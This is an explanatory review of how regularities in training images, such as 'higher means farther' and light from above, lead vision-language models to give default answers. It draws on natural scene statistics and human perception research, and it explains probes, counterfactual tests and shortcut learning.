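# Visual competence and data defaults: how regularities in training images shape what vision-language models report

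## Perceiving a scene and guessing what is usual

A vision-language model takes pictures and text as input and answers in text. People use such models to caption photographs, read charts, describe a room to a blind user and, increasingly, steer robots. The models learn from very large collections of pictures, which contain regularities: the ground is at the bottom, light comes from above, and dogs have four legs. A model can therefore answer a question about a picture correctly either by extracting the relevant fact from the picture or by giving the answer that is usual for pictures of that sort. On ordinary photographs, both methods mostly lead to the same answer.

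When a level camera looks out over flat ground, more distant ground appears higher in the frame, closer to the horizon. In a street photograph, a bus behind a parked van therefore stands higher than the van. A model that always picks the higher object as the farther one will be right about this photograph and most other street photographs. It will be wrong when a traffic signal hangs over the nearest lane and a car is far down the road, because the signal appears above the car. *Why Far Looks Up* (Min, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern in several openly available models. On the distance questions of one benchmark (a standard set of test questions), the large model Qwen3-VL-235B answered 73.3% correctly when the farther object was the higher one and 41.7% when it was the lower one.

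### How a picture becomes an answer

Most vision-language models combine an image encoder with a language model. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) describes the usual encoder, which cuts the image into square patches, for example 16 by 16 pixels, turns each patch into a vector (a list of numbers) and adds a code for the patch's position in the grid. Layers of computation then mix information between patches, so the vector for a patch of brown fur also carries information about the dog around it. The resulting vectors are called image tokens.

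Models use the place codes to tell left from right. Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?*, mirrored the horizontal codes without moving any pixels. On 84% to 93% of left-right questions, three models then gave the same answer as they give when the image itself is mirrored. Each question had only two possible answers, so some of these matches come from the change simply disrupting the models, but the result fits other evidence that models do take left and right from the picture.

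A smaller network, the connector, converts the image tokens into vectors of the size that the language model works with. Designs differ in how much they squeeze. In the comparison by Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Embeddings*, the connector of the LLaVA model passes on all 576 image tokens, while that of Qwen2.5-VL merges neighbours in fours and passes on 144. The language model receives these tokens together with the words of the question and produces the answer one word or word-piece at a time. If $v$ stands for the image tokens, the model assigns to a text of three pieces, $a$, $b$ and $c$, the probability

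$$P(a \mid v) \times P(b \mid v, a) \times P(c \mid v, a, b).$$

Longer texts continue the chain, with each piece depending on the earlier pieces and on the picture. The formula does not determine how much each piece depends on either.

Training determines how much a model relies on the image and how much on what is usual. Developers usually train the language model first, on text alone, to predict the next piece of text. They then attach the encoder and continue training on pictures paired with text. *Learning to See Before Seeing* (Han, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses one million captioned images to train the connector while the encoder and language model stay frozen. It then trains the model to respond using 3.5 million worked examples of questions and instructions, about two million of which include pictures. Training scores the model by the probability it assigns to the next piece of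 the reference text. The score for "yellow" is the same whether the model used the pixels of the banana or the word "banana".

Some experimental models have no separate encoder and feed the patches straight into one shared network, so the question of what the encoder passes on does not cleanly apply to them. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026) tests several of these models and reports that they fall behind mainly on reading text and charts.

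### Priors, image evidence and defaults

A prior is how strongly a model, or a person, favours an answer before taking the picture into account. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Words Speak Louder than Images*, measure it with sentences that have a gap. One reads "Some women are playing __ on the beach", and the accompanying photograph shows women playing soccer while some men play volleyball. Without the photograph, the model prefers "volleyball". The score compares the probability of the word that the model prefers from text alone, $\hat{w}$, with that of the correct word, $w^{*}$:

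$$p_{\text{ling}} = \frac{P(\hat{w})}{P(\hat{w}) + P(w^{*})}.$$

If a model given only the text assigned "volleyball" a probability of 0.60 and "soccer" 0.03, the score would be about 0.95. Across 2,839 items and five models, higher scores were associated with fewer correct completions when the picture was included.

Image evidence is anything in the present picture that counts for or against an answer. A default is an answer that a model gives because it is usual in the training data, whatever the picture shows about the matter in question. The definition includes "about the matter in question" because a model can use the picture and still give a default. In the case of the bus and the van, a model that picks the higher object must locate both objects in the frame, but it does not use evidence about distance itself, such as which object hides part of the other.

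Defaults are often good guesses. Zou and Marttinen (2026), in *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models*, examined indoor photographs with measured depth and found that the lower of two objects was nearer in 76.3% of the pairs with a clear difference in height. Cui and colleagues say that following such a cue becomes a shortcut only where the image contradicts it.

Test items therefore need to be sorted into consistent examples, where the usual answer is right, and counter examples, where it is wrong. Min and colleagues sorted the distance questions of EmbSpatial-Bench, a benchmark of indoor views, in this way. The rule "higher means farther" held in 976 questions and failed in 129, and another 101 were too close to call. Because such a set has so few counter examples, a model's average score is a poor measure of how well it handles them. An atypical scene, also called out-of-distribution,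 is one that breaks a regularity of the training pictures, such as a car on its roof or an ordinary kitchen photographed from the ceiling.

### A test for telling them apart

One can test whether an answer follows the picture by changing the relevant fact, keeping the usual context fixed, and seeing whether the answer changes too. For example, a photograph of cars driving through a junction under a green light can be edited to make the light red while leaving the moving cars unchanged. If the model still answers "green" when asked "What colour is the light?", it is probably inferring the colour from the cars. An image with one such change that makes the usual answer false is called a counterfactual image. The test also works in reverse. If the cars are removed from the original photograph and the light is left green, the answer should stay the same.

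Removing the picture takes less work, and researchers often do it, but it takes away both the fact and the context. In *Decodable Is Not Grounded*, Liao, Shen and colleagues (2026) show what this method can and cannot reveal. They asked the model Qwen2.5-VL-7B where one object lay relative to another, first with the photograph and then with a plain grey image, and scored each question as a choice between two opposites.

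| Direction asked about | Correct with the photograph | Correct with a grey image |
|---|---|---|
| Left or right | 82.4% | 49.4% |
| Above or below | 58.5% | 59.6% |
| In front or behind | 31.4% | 45.1% |

The left-right answers depended on the photograph, while the above-below answers did not and leaned heavily towards "above", which makes them a pure default. The front-behind answers were worse with the photograph than without it, so something visible in it was leading to wrong answers. Comparison with a grey image can establish this, but identifying the cue responsible requires altering the suspected cue while keeping the true distances the same.

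Blurring an image removes detail but leaves the gist of the scene. In *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026) blurred the images of twelve benchmarks step by step and found that a substantial share of answers stayed the same at every step and were still marked correct.

### Three causes of a wrong answer

A model that reports the repainted light as green has failed the test, but the failure alone does not show why. The encoder or connector may have lost the lamp's colour. The colour may have reached the language model, which gave the usual answer anyway. Or the model may be unable to do the task for any lamp in any scene.

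Lost detail is the most familiar explanation. Li and colleagues trained a network to rebuild the encoder's output from what the connector passes on, and mapped where the rebuilding failed. For one photograph and the question "What is the fifth number?", LLaVA wrongly answered "18", and several of the patches that held the answer were among the worst rebuilt. Their broader measure, which compares each image's nearest neighbours (the images with the most similar vectors) before and after the connector, is harder to interpret. For Qwen2.5-VL, nearly 90% of the neighbour ordering disappeared. Yet the same model's vectors were better for finding matching bird photographs after the connector than before it, so a connector can rearrange information without destroying what a task needs.

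To show that a detail was encoded and then overridden, researchers look inside the model, usually by training a simple classifier, called a probe, to recover the detail from the model's internal vectors. Zou and Marttinen built artificial scenes in which the nearer object sits higher in the frame. Qwen3-VL-8B correctly named the nearer object in 42.8% of them, below the 50% expected from guessing, while a probe on its vectors for the two objects recovered the right order in 99.0%. Strengthening that internal signal without changing the picture raised the model's accuracy to 71.4%. This is good evidence that the information was present and that something else determined the answer.

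Colour gives a similar result. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open models on pictures of recoloured objects, such as a blue banana. The models' internal vectors generally encoded the change of colour about as strongly when the model favoured "yellow" as when it favoured "blue". Larger models followed the picture more often. In the InternVL2 family, the 8-billion-parameter model favoured the pictured colour over the usual one on 58% of images, and the 26-billion-parameter model did so on 87%.

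Probes can mislead, though. In the experiment with grey images, a probe recovered "above" or "below" from the model's vectors 94% of the time, even though those answers did not depend on the photograph. Liao and colleagues conclude that the probe was detecting the model's bias towards "above". A probe result therefore needs a control in which the picture changes. Zou and Marttinen ran one, and accuracy fell from 99% to 49% when they substituted an unrelated image.

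Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, asked two models of about 7 billion parameters about colour, material and shape, and used probes to estimate what share of wrong answers occurred even though the model had encoded the evidence needed. The estimates were 84.4% for LLaVA-1.6 and 70.0% for Qwen2.5-VL, with cautious lower bounds of 77.5% and 61.0% that rest on an assumption about how probes err. These figures are high, but evidence can go unused without being overruled by a default. *VLMs Need Words* (2026) reports that models do worse on shapes that have no name, even when their internal vectors hold enough information, and a nameless shape has no obvious usual answer to fall back on. *Vision language models are blind* (2024) had already shown that encoders retained enough information to solve simple puzzles about circles and line charts that the complete models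 failed.

A model's inability to do a task is easiest to recognise when the task has no usual answer. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) describes a test that shows objects made of 10 to 15 coloured blocks from two sides and asks for the number of blocks of each colour. People answered correctly 93.3% of the time. The best of sixteen models, a group that included GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, did so 7.2% of the time. A probe recovered the exact counts from the visual input of one model, Qwen3.5-27B, for 65.0% of the objects, but the model's own answers were correct for only 3.0%. So a model can fail to use visual information even when there is no default answer to give instead. Further training on 800 examples raised that model's accuracy to 68.6%, which suggests that it had never learned the procedure.

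A model that cannot do a task can also seem to have no default. In an artificial tunnel that Min and colleagues built, where guessing gives 0.5, the small model NVILA-Lite-2B scored about 0.50 on consistent examples and 0.47 on counter examples. The narrow gap means only that it could not judge distance there. A model with a default does well on consistent examples and poorly on counter examples, and its errors fall on the usual answer. Lost detail can produce exactly the same pattern, because a model that lacks the fact can do no better than give the usual answer. In that case, only examining the model's internal representations can distinguish a default from lost detail.

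### Defaults from pictures and defaults from text

A model can learn what is usual from either text or images. Text alone can teach it a lot about the visible world, such as that bananas are yellow and that people play volleyball on beaches. Han and colleagues trained sixteen language models, each on a single kind of text, and then gave them all the same training with pictures. The models' scores on visual questions differed with the text they had started from. The best models had started with code, mathematics and academic writing, or with descriptive writing on subjects such as arts and food.

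Other regularities rarely appear in writing. Few writers mention that the farther of two cars was higher in the photograph, so a model's tendency to judge the higher object as farther away most likely comes from images and the questions paired with them. Many defaults will come from both text and images, since bananas, for example, are yellow in photographs as well as in written descriptions.

The obvious check is to ask the question without the picture, as Fang and colleagues do with their gapped sentences. This finds preferences that words alone can trigger, but it does not show where they came from, because training on picture questions changes the language model too. A model may favour "above" without any image because that was the more frequent answer in its picture training. Comparing the model with the same language model from before that training would be more informative. The origin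 matters for repair because adding unusual photographs is a natural remedy for a preference learned from photographs, but may do less against one learned from a far larger body of text.

### Where the wrong answers fall

When a captioning model relies on a default, it occasionally reports a false detail. The consequences are more serious for a vision-language agent, which uses such a model to choose actions, and for a vision-language-action model, which outputs the actions directly. *Fusion to Enhance* (2025) gives the example of a model that infers from a busy street that pedestrians have a green light, then reports the light as something it observed. In an example from *VisionPulse* (2026), a model infers the state of a traffic light from a car's motion. Both inferences are usually sensible. Suppose that moving cars mean a green light in 999 of every 1,000 junction scenes. A model that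 relies on the cars will then be wrong in only one scene, where a driver is running a red light.

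## What vision science has measured in scenes and in photographs

Natural scene statistics are measured frequencies of distances, surface slants, contour directions, lighting and object arrangements in the world. Vision scientists collect them because infinitely many combinations of surfaces and lights could have produced the same flat image, and a viewer who favours the common combinations will be right more often. The same measurements help to predict where a vision-language model could score well by always giving the usual answer. The less a property varies from scene to scene, the more often that answer is right.

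### Surfaces below, at and above the horizon

A fair survey of the world needs locations that nobody chose for their looks or convenience. Most earlier measurements came from sites on or near university campuses. For *The Southampton-York Natural Scenes (SYNS) dataset*, Adams, Elder and colleagues (2016) used mapping software to choose three random points in each of the 19 accessible types of land use within a 5,000-square-kilometre circle around Southampton in southern England. They added six indoor types, such as offices, living rooms and cafés, for 25 categories in total, but for these they often had to use whatever rooms they could get into.

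At each point the team set up a laser scanner 165 cm above the ground, roughly at eye height. The scanner timed the return of light pulses to measure the distance to the nearest surface, covering a full circle horizontally and from 45° below the horizon to straight overhead. The team used these distances to calculate how each patch of surface was oriented relative to the viewer. Slant is the angle between the line of sight and the perpendicular to the surface. It is 0° for a wall that the viewer faces squarely and close to 90° for a surface viewed edge-on. Tilt is the direction in which the surface leans, which distinguishes floors, ceilings and walls on either side.

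Before calling anything a regularity, one has to know what a world without regularities would look like. If surfaces faced every direction equally often, large slants would be more common than small ones, in proportion to $\sin\phi$, where $\phi$ is the slant. But a slanted patch also takes up less of the view, in proportion to $\cos\phi$. The slants that a viewer met would therefore follow

$$p(\phi) = 2\sin\phi\cos\phi = \sin 2\phi,$$

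a curve that peaks at 45° and falls to zero at 0° and 90°. Indoor scenes come closest to it. In natural outdoor scenes the frequency climbs steadily with slant and peaks near 90°, which Adams and colleagues put down to the large expanse of ground that stretches away towards the horizon.

The surfaces a viewer sees also depend heavily on the direction of gaze. Outdoors, a viewer looking down sees mostly horizontal surfaces from above. Tree trunks and walls are more common around the horizon, and ceilings and leaf canopies are more common higher up. On level ground, the height of gaze also determines the distance. A patch's height in the view is therefore a good clue to its slant and, in open country, its distance. Brightness is another clue to distance, since earlier laser surveys found that more distant surfaces tend to be darker.

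The measured distributions give no such help with left and right, because surfaces that face left are about as common as surfaces that face right. This agrees with the grey-image experiment of Liao and colleagues, in which a model could tell left from right only with the photograph but favoured "above" with or without it. The agreement is only suggestive, because the model's answers could also reflect how often each word appears in training questions.

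The survey may explain why people tend to judge surfaces as facing them more squarely than they do. Indoors and with a level gaze, roughly the conditions in a vision laboratory, the distribution of surface slants has a strong peak near 0°, where a surface faces the viewer squarely. Natural outdoor scenes have no such peak, so a bias suited to indoor scenes would mislead viewers there.

Each scan took about six and a half minutes, so the team avoided busy times, wind and rain, and afterwards replaced passing cars and pedestrians in the data with the background behind them. The team also left out mines and stretches of water. The survey is therefore a good guide to where the ground and walls are in one part of England, but much less useful for scenes such as a crowded junction or a flooded road.

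### Horizontal and vertical contours

*The tilt illusion arises from an efficient reallocation of neural coding resources* (2025) shows that horizontal and vertical lines outnumber oblique ones in photographs of both natural and human-made settings. The excess is unsurprising in towns, because buildings are full of upright and level edges.

The directions in which surfaces lean in depth follow a similar pattern. Kim and Burge (2020), in *Natural scene statistics predict how humans pool information across space*, computed 600 million surface tilts from laser measurements and found sharp peaks at the four main directions, which correspond to floors, ceilings and walls on either side. People then viewed the same scenes through small circular windows and turned a pointer to show which way the surface leaned. A model that averaged over neighbouring patches, in a way suited to how real surfaces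 continue, predicted their answers better than a model that used each patch alone. *The lawful imprecision of human surface tilt estimation in natural scenes* reports that, in related experiments, people's estimates clustered at the same four directions and were more erratic when the true tilt lay between them.

Researchers have directly compared the human bias for lines in a flat image with the measured frequencies of line directions. The review *Learning what to expect (in visual perception)* describes an experiment in which people compared the orientations of two patterns. When the patterns were hard to read, their judgments shifted strongly towards horizontal and vertical. The experimenters used these errors to infer people's prior, which matched the distribution of line directions in a collection of photographs. However, people usually hold the camera level when they take photographs.

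One explanation of such a match is that the visual system gives its finest discrimination to the orientations it meets most. If $J(\theta)$ measures how precisely neural responses distinguish an orientation $\theta$ from its neighbours (a quantity called Fisher information), an efficient system would satisfy

$$p(\theta) \propto \sqrt{J(\theta)},$$

where $p(\theta)$ is how often the orientation occurs. Brain recordings give some support. According to *Neural tuning instantiates prior expectations in the human visual system*, early visual responses favour horizontal lines and, less strongly, vertical ones, so the prior is already part of the measurement and needs no separate group of neurons. A prior can thus shape what a viewer registers as well as how the viewer guesses when evidence runs out. If an image encoder worked in this way, asking the model the same question without the picture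 would not reveal the bias.

### Which objects occur together, and where

Unlike surfaces and contours, objects have names, so someone has to label them before they can be counted. For *Statistics of high-level scene context*, Greene (2013) and three other annotators outlined and named 48,167 objects in 3,499 photographs of 16 kinds of scene, from bathrooms to mountains, using 617 different labels.

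Of these kinds of object, 48% appeared in only one kind of scene, and only 9% of all possible pairs of objects ever appeared together. The photographs were so regular that a simple classifier, given only a list of the objects in a scene, could name the kind of scene correctly 92% of the time, compared with about 6% by guessing. Adding which quarter of the picture each object was in did not help, because most objects keep to similar positions whatever the scene. Ceilings, carpets and skies vary little in position, while toys, baskets and calendars can appear almost anywhere.

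Greene distinguishes how often an object appears in a kind of scene from how strongly the object identifies the scene. Chairs were in 99% of the conference rooms, but a chair is weak evidence of a conference room because dining rooms and offices have them too. Computer keyboards appeared only in offices. The frequency of an object in a kind of scene, $P(\text{object} \mid \text{scene})$, determines how well a model could do by assuming that the usual things are present. Cars were in 89% of the street photographs and people in 54%. Cars were in 78% of the highway photographs, but people were not among the ten most common objects there. The tenth, the streetlight, was in 28%, so people were in at most 28%. A model that always answered "no" when asked whether a highway photograph contained a person would therefore be right for at least 72% of these pictures, but wrong for every picture with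 a person in it.

Such counts also matter for designing tests. Psychologists have usually relied on intuition to decide which objects belong in a scene, and so have confused plausible objects with common ones. One well-known experiment used a sand castle as the object that fits a beach, although most beaches have none. A picture of a beach without a sand castle would be a poor counterexample, because the usual answer, that there is no sand castle, would still be correct.

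Human brain activity also reflects which objects usually appear together. *Object representations in the human brain reflect the co-occurrence statistics* describes an experiment in which people viewed isolated objects while a scanner recorded their brain activity. In regions that respond to scenes, the activity followed which objects appear together in pictures. In regions that respond to objects, a measure based on which object names appear together in language predicted the activity better. The human brain therefore reflects regularities in pictures and in text partly separately.

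### What people add when they choose the picture

A laser scanner at a random point records whatever is there. A photographer picks the subject, the moment, the angle and the distance, and the regularity that these choices add is photographer bias. In symbols, the frequency of a kind of view $x$ in a photo collection is

$$P(x \mid \text{photographed}) = \frac{P(\text{photographed} \mid x)\,P(x)}{P(\text{photographed})}.$$

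A survey of random places and directions estimates $P(x)$. Suppose that a camera pointed at random in a kitchen would face a bare stretch of wall 30% of the time, and that people are a tenth as likely to photograph that view as any other. Bare walls would then make up only about 4% of kitchen photographs. Sunsets and weddings, by contrast, make up a far larger share of photographs than of what people see. Even careful measurements of the world therefore cannot replace measurements of the training images.

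Viewpoint is the classic example. In 1981 the psychologists Palmer, Rosch and Chase asked people to rate, imagine and photograph familiar objects, and found that they largely agreed on the best view. This view, called the canonical perspective, was commonly from slightly above and showed the front and one side. People also named objects faster from it. Later counts of camera angles in collections of car photographs found a few directions heavily over-represented, whereas someone walking through a car park would see cars from all sides.

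In Greene's collection, photographers also tended to place the object that best identified the scene near the centre of the picture, while objects picked at random showed no such tendency. The centre is a property of the frame and has no meaning for a person standing in a room. Doors, windows and plants also appeared higher in indoor photographs than in outdoor ones, although a door stands on the ground in both places. Greene attributes this partly to the depth of the scenes and partly to how people frame them.

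Camera height affects nearly all of these figures. Adams and colleagues worked at human eye height to study what people see. For *Temporal Statistics of Natural Image Sequences*, Schwegmann, Lindemann and Egelhaaf (2014) put their camera about half a metre above the ground because they were interested in what flying insects see. They expected camera height to change the amounts they measured but not the general trend from ground to sky. People take most photographs while standing or sitting. A small delivery robot films a street from well below those heights, and a security camera films it from well above them.

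Photo collections also differ from one another. Greene trained a second classifier on six crude measures of each picture, such as the number of objects, their average size and how evenly they were spaced. It correctly classified 61% of scenes within the main collection, many of whose pictures came from the web and from books. On a second set of 1,220 more casual pictures, which users had uploaded of their own surroundings, accuracy fell to 17%, still better than chance. Different people had labelled the second set under looser rules, which must account for some of the drop.

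### Memory drifts towards the likeliest distance

Views of rooms have a typical distance, because people rarely stand right against a wall and rooms are only so deep. Lin, Hafri and Bonner (2022), in *Scene Memories Are Biased Toward High-Probability Views*, measured this distance and tested whether memory is biased toward it. Psychologists had known since 1989 that people often remember a scene as if they had stood farther back and seen more of it, an error called boundary extension. Later work with more varied pictures found the opposite error, boundary contraction, about equally often. Nobody had explained why some pictures produce extension and others contraction.

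The measurements came from SUN RGB-D, a public set of 10,335 indoor images with a distance for every pixel. Researchers collected the images while walking through universities, houses and furniture shops with a camera and a depth sensor, so the set is somewhere between a random survey and a photo album. Lin and colleagues averaged the distance over all pixels in each image, then plotted how often each average occurred in each kind of room. The most common average was about 1.6 metres for bathrooms and 2.65 metres for furniture shops. From each kind of room, they chose images with averages near the shortest, the most common and the longest.

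In the experiments, a picture appeared for 150 milliseconds, followed by scrambled images for 250 milliseconds and then a second picture for one second. Participants rated whether the second picture looked closer or farther than the first, on a scale from −2 (much closer) to +2 (much farther). The two pictures were always identical, though nobody told the participants. A negative score means the second picture looked closer, so the participant remembered the first as farther away than it was.

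The first experiment used 117 photographs and the second used 135 new ones. Because different photographs show different kitchens, something other than distance might have caused the errors. So for the third experiment, the team built 16 rooms on a computer and rendered each from three distances.

| Experiment | People in the analysis | Close views | Most common distance | Far views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
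| First set of photographs | 27 | −0.15 | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| Second set of photographs | 58 | −0.18 | −0.01 | 0.10 |
| Computer-built rooms | 85 | −0.29 | −0.06 | 0.39 |

In all three experiments, people remembered close views as farther away and far views as closer, while views at the most common distance did not drift reliably in either direction. This counts against the rival idea that familiar views produce the most boundary extension because people can most easily imagine what lies beyond their edges. Lin and colleagues also checked whether the drift came from participants learning the average distance of the pictures in the experiment. If so, it should have grown as the session went on, but it weakened for close views in the first experiment and stayed the same in the second.

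The effect is consistent but small. If about one answer in seven were "a bit closer" and the rest were "the same", the score would be −0.15. Distance accounted for about 29% of the variation between photographs. The team also excluded many participants, including 42 out of 100 in the second experiment, mostly through checks for attention and repetitive answers.

It is still unclear whether people have one typical distance in mind for all rooms or one for each kind of room. At about 1.6 metres, bathrooms scored 0.12 and other rooms −0.16, which suggests that people treat bathrooms differently. But if memory drifted towards the typical distance for a bathroom, bathrooms at that distance should have scored about zero. The comparison used only six images of bathrooms and six of other rooms, too few to settle the question.

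In *Perceived Distance Alters Memory for Scene Boundaries*, Hafri, Wadhwa and Bonner (2022) give stronger evidence that distance itself is responsible. They took distant views from above, blurred the top and bottom and brightened the colours, so that a real railway bridge looked like part of a model train set. The objects and their layout stayed the same, but people now remembered the scenes as farther away than before. In seven experiments with 1,100 adults, they also tested a quite different way of changing the apparent distance, which had the same effect.

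Boundary extension also depends on depth of field, the range of distances that a camera keeps sharp. *Predictive Processing of Scene Layout Depends on Naturalistic Depth of Field* reports four experiments with 125 adults, in which pictures with a natural-looking depth of field produced more boundary extension than pictures without it, even for distant views. A pull towards the typical distance does not predict this result. The experiments favour the older view that people fill in what they expect beyond the frame, though both processes may well occur. The photographer's choice of lens setting therefore also affects how viewers respond to pictures in a collection.

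### Light from above, and how people acquire a prior

Light usually comes from overhead, and people rely on this when they judge shape. A grey disc that is bright at the top and dark at the bottom looks like a bump. A dent lit from below would have the same shading, but hardly anyone sees it that way. The direction people assume is above and slightly to the left. The evidence that light usually comes from overhead is less exact than the evidence about surfaces. Adams and colleagues treat overhead light as a matter of common experience. The SYNS data include photographs of the full sphere around each point, which could be used to measure the light, but their 2016 analysis covers only surfaces.

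Colombo (2017), in *Bayesian cognitive science, predictive brains, and the nativism debate*, uses the assumption that light comes from above to examine what a prior is and where it could come from. On the Bayesian account of perception, a viewer multiplies the prior odds of two explanations by how much better one of them accounts for the image. Suppose a viewer takes light from above to be nine times as likely as light from below, and finds bumps and dents equally likely. A bump lit from above and a dent lit from below explain the shaded disc equally well, so the odds stay at nine to one and the viewer sees a bump with 90% confidence. If the scene also contains a faint shadow that is twenty times as likely under light from below, the odds become twenty to nine in favour of a dent.

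In an experiment by Morgenstern and colleagues that Colombo describes, shadows with so little contrast that people could barely see them were enough to override the assumption about light. That assumption is a prior, because people drop it when evidence contradicts it. A model with a default keeps giving its usual answer despite such evidence. A model and a person that share a bias on ambiguous pictures may therefore still behave differently on clear ones.

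Experience can also change the assumption that light comes from above. In a study by Adams, Graf and Ernst, adults first judged whether shaded shapes were bumps or dents, and their answers implied light from roughly overhead. They then trained on shapes that appeared to be lit from the side. After each judgment they could feel the shape, which confirmed that the light came from the side. When they judged the original shapes again, the direction they assumed had moved significantly towards the side. It had also moved in a second task, in which they judged which side of an object was lighter.

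Adams, Kerrigan and Graf (2010), in *Efficient Visual Recalibration from Either Visual or Haptic Feedback*, trained people for several hours and found that visual feedback could change the assumption that light comes from above, as touch feedback could. However, *Modification of the convexity prior but not the light-from-above prior* reports that training with sight and touch changed the assumed light direction when people judged shapes but not when they searched for an odd shape among many. A change seen in one task may therefore not appear in another that relies on the same assumption.

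None of this establishes how people came to assume that light comes from above. An assumption could be inborn and still open to change, or learned early and then hard to shift. Chickens raised in cages lit from below still behaved as if light came from above, which suggests that the assumption is inborn in chickens. In children between 4 and 12, however, its influence grows with age, and younger children rely more on a general expectation that shapes bulge outwards. One explanation is that light has no constant direction relative to a baby's body until the baby can stand and walk. Colombo concludes that finding a prior doesn't establish its origin, and the same caution applies to the memory for rooms and the preference for upright lines.

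For contours, there is at least some evidence that early experience shapes the visual system. *Edge structure influences infants' and toddlers' engagement with natural scenes* notes that horizontals and verticals are over-represented in what babies see at three weeks. It also describes classic experiments in which kittens were raised seeing only horizontal or only vertical lines. The kittens behaved as if blind to the direction they had never seen, and the bias in their brain cells persisted even after years of normal vision. However, such extreme conditions reveal little about how much of the ordinary human preference for horizontals and verticals comes from learning.

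Lin and colleagues propose to settle the matter for viewing distance by showing people many scenes with an artificial distribution of distances and testing whether their memory errors change to match. They suspect that outweighing a lifetime of looking at rooms would take a great deal of training. The experiment is easier with a model, because a developer can change the training pictures and retrain it from scratch.

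## How training turns a regularity into a default

Training scores a vision-language model by the probability $p$ it gives to each next piece of the reference text. The usual penalty is $-\log p$, and its average over the training data is the cross-entropy loss.

Suppose that a model can see cars driving through a junction but cannot make out the traffic light, and that the reference answer is "green" for a share $f$ of such pictures. If the model gives "green" the probability $q$, its average penalty is

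$$L(q) = -f\log q - (1-f)\log(1-q),$$

which is smallest at $q = f$. With $f = 0.9$, the model pays 0.33 if it gives "green" a probability of 90%, 0.69 at 50% and 0.47 at 99%. Training therefore pushes the model to reproduce the frequencies in its data, for whatever kinds of picture it can tell apart.

If the light is green in 90% of the training examples, a model that can't see the light predicts best by giving "green" a probability of 90%. But tests and applications commonly use only the most probable answer, so the model answers "green" every time.

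### The answer as prior plus evidence

Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, use Bayes' rule to work out how a model would weigh a picture against a text passage that supports a different answer. Without the passage, the rule has two terms. For a question $q$, a picture $v$, the usual answer $a$ and a rival answer $b$,

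$$\log\frac{P(a \mid v,q)}{P(b \mid v,q)} = \log\frac{P(a \mid q)}{P(b \mid q)} + \log\frac{P(v \mid a,q)}{P(v \mid b,q)}.$$

The left side is the log-odds of the two answers, which is positive when the model favours $a$. The first term on the right is the prior and the second is the image evidence.

Suppose the question mentions the moving cars, and the light is green in 999 of every 1,000 such cases. The prior is then $\log 999$, or about 6.9 in favour of "green". A sharp view of a red lamp might be a million times as likely if the light is red than if it is green, which contributes −13.8, and the model answers "red" with odds of about 1,000 to 1. In fog, the same view might be only a hundred times as likely under red, which contributes −4.6, and the model answers "green" with a probability of 91%. If the encoder loses the lamp altogether, the evidence contributes zero and the answer depends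 only on the prior.

Barua and colleagues also allow a model to give evidence more or less weight than Bayes' rule would. In the simplified case,

$$\text{log-odds} = \pi_0 + \beta e,$$

where $\pi_0$ is the prior, $e$ the image evidence and $\beta$ its weight, which Bayes' rule sets at 1. With a weight of 0.4, even the sharp view of the red lamp contributes only −5.5, and the model answers "green". A wrong answer can thus come from weak evidence or from strong evidence with too little weight, and a sharper image encoder would be the natural remedy only for weak evidence. Vankadaru and DuTell (2026), in *Believing Is Seeing*, found that image clarity and prior strength do add up in roughly this way, though together they explain only 3% to 10% of the variation between answers.

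A strong prior can also outweigh evidence that the model has read correctly. Fang and colleagues selected items on which models had correctly answered separate questions about the relevant visual facts. The models still completed fewer sentences correctly when the wording strongly suggested another answer. The team then wrote 500 pairs of captions that mentioned the same visual facts but differed in how strongly they suggested the wrong word. Weakening the suggestion could change the model's answer even though its reading of those facts stayed the same.

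### When two cues agree

The habit of judging higher objects to be farther away depends on the picture, so it is not a prior in this sense. Explaining it requires considering two cues within the picture, height in the frame and evidence about distance itself.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 training questions about which of two objects is farther away, distance evidence always gives the right answer, and height gives it in 990 cases. A model that gives each answer a 50% probability has an average loss of 0.693. A model that uses only height, and gives its chosen answer a 99% probability, has an average loss of 0.056. Using height alone therefore removes 92% of the loss, leaving only 8% to train the model to use distance evidence.

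That remainder also has less influence on the model as training goes on. On a two-choice question, training pushes the log-odds of the correct answer with a strength of $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives that answer. At the start, each of the 1,000 examples pushes the model towards using distance evidence with a strength of 0.5, or 500 in total. Once the model relies on height, the 990 consistent examples push with a strength of 0.01 each and the 10 counterexamples with 0.99 each, for a total of 19.8, or 4% of the original push. Because some push remains, a model might still learn to use distance evidence if training went on long enough and the evidence was easy to extract.

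In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) use the term "shortcut" for a rule of this kind, which does well on standard tests but fails under more demanding conditions. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training set, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes appeared elsewhere, because it had learned to tell them apart by location. A rule based on shape, or on the number of white pixels, would have fitted the training pictures equally well.

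Experiments with small networks suggest which cue a network learns when several would work. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, stacked a handwritten digit on top of a photograph of a vehicle. A zero always came with a car and a one with a truck, so either half was enough to identify the class. The trained networks did no better than chance when the team shuffled the digits, but shuffling the vehicles made no difference. The networks had learned the simpler half and ignored the other, and they remained confident when the two halves indicated different classes. In other artificial data, networks used the simplest cue even when more complex ones were more reliable. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, proved that if a straight-line rule can separate the classes, a network with one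 hidden layer depends mainly on that rule, however many complex cues are available.

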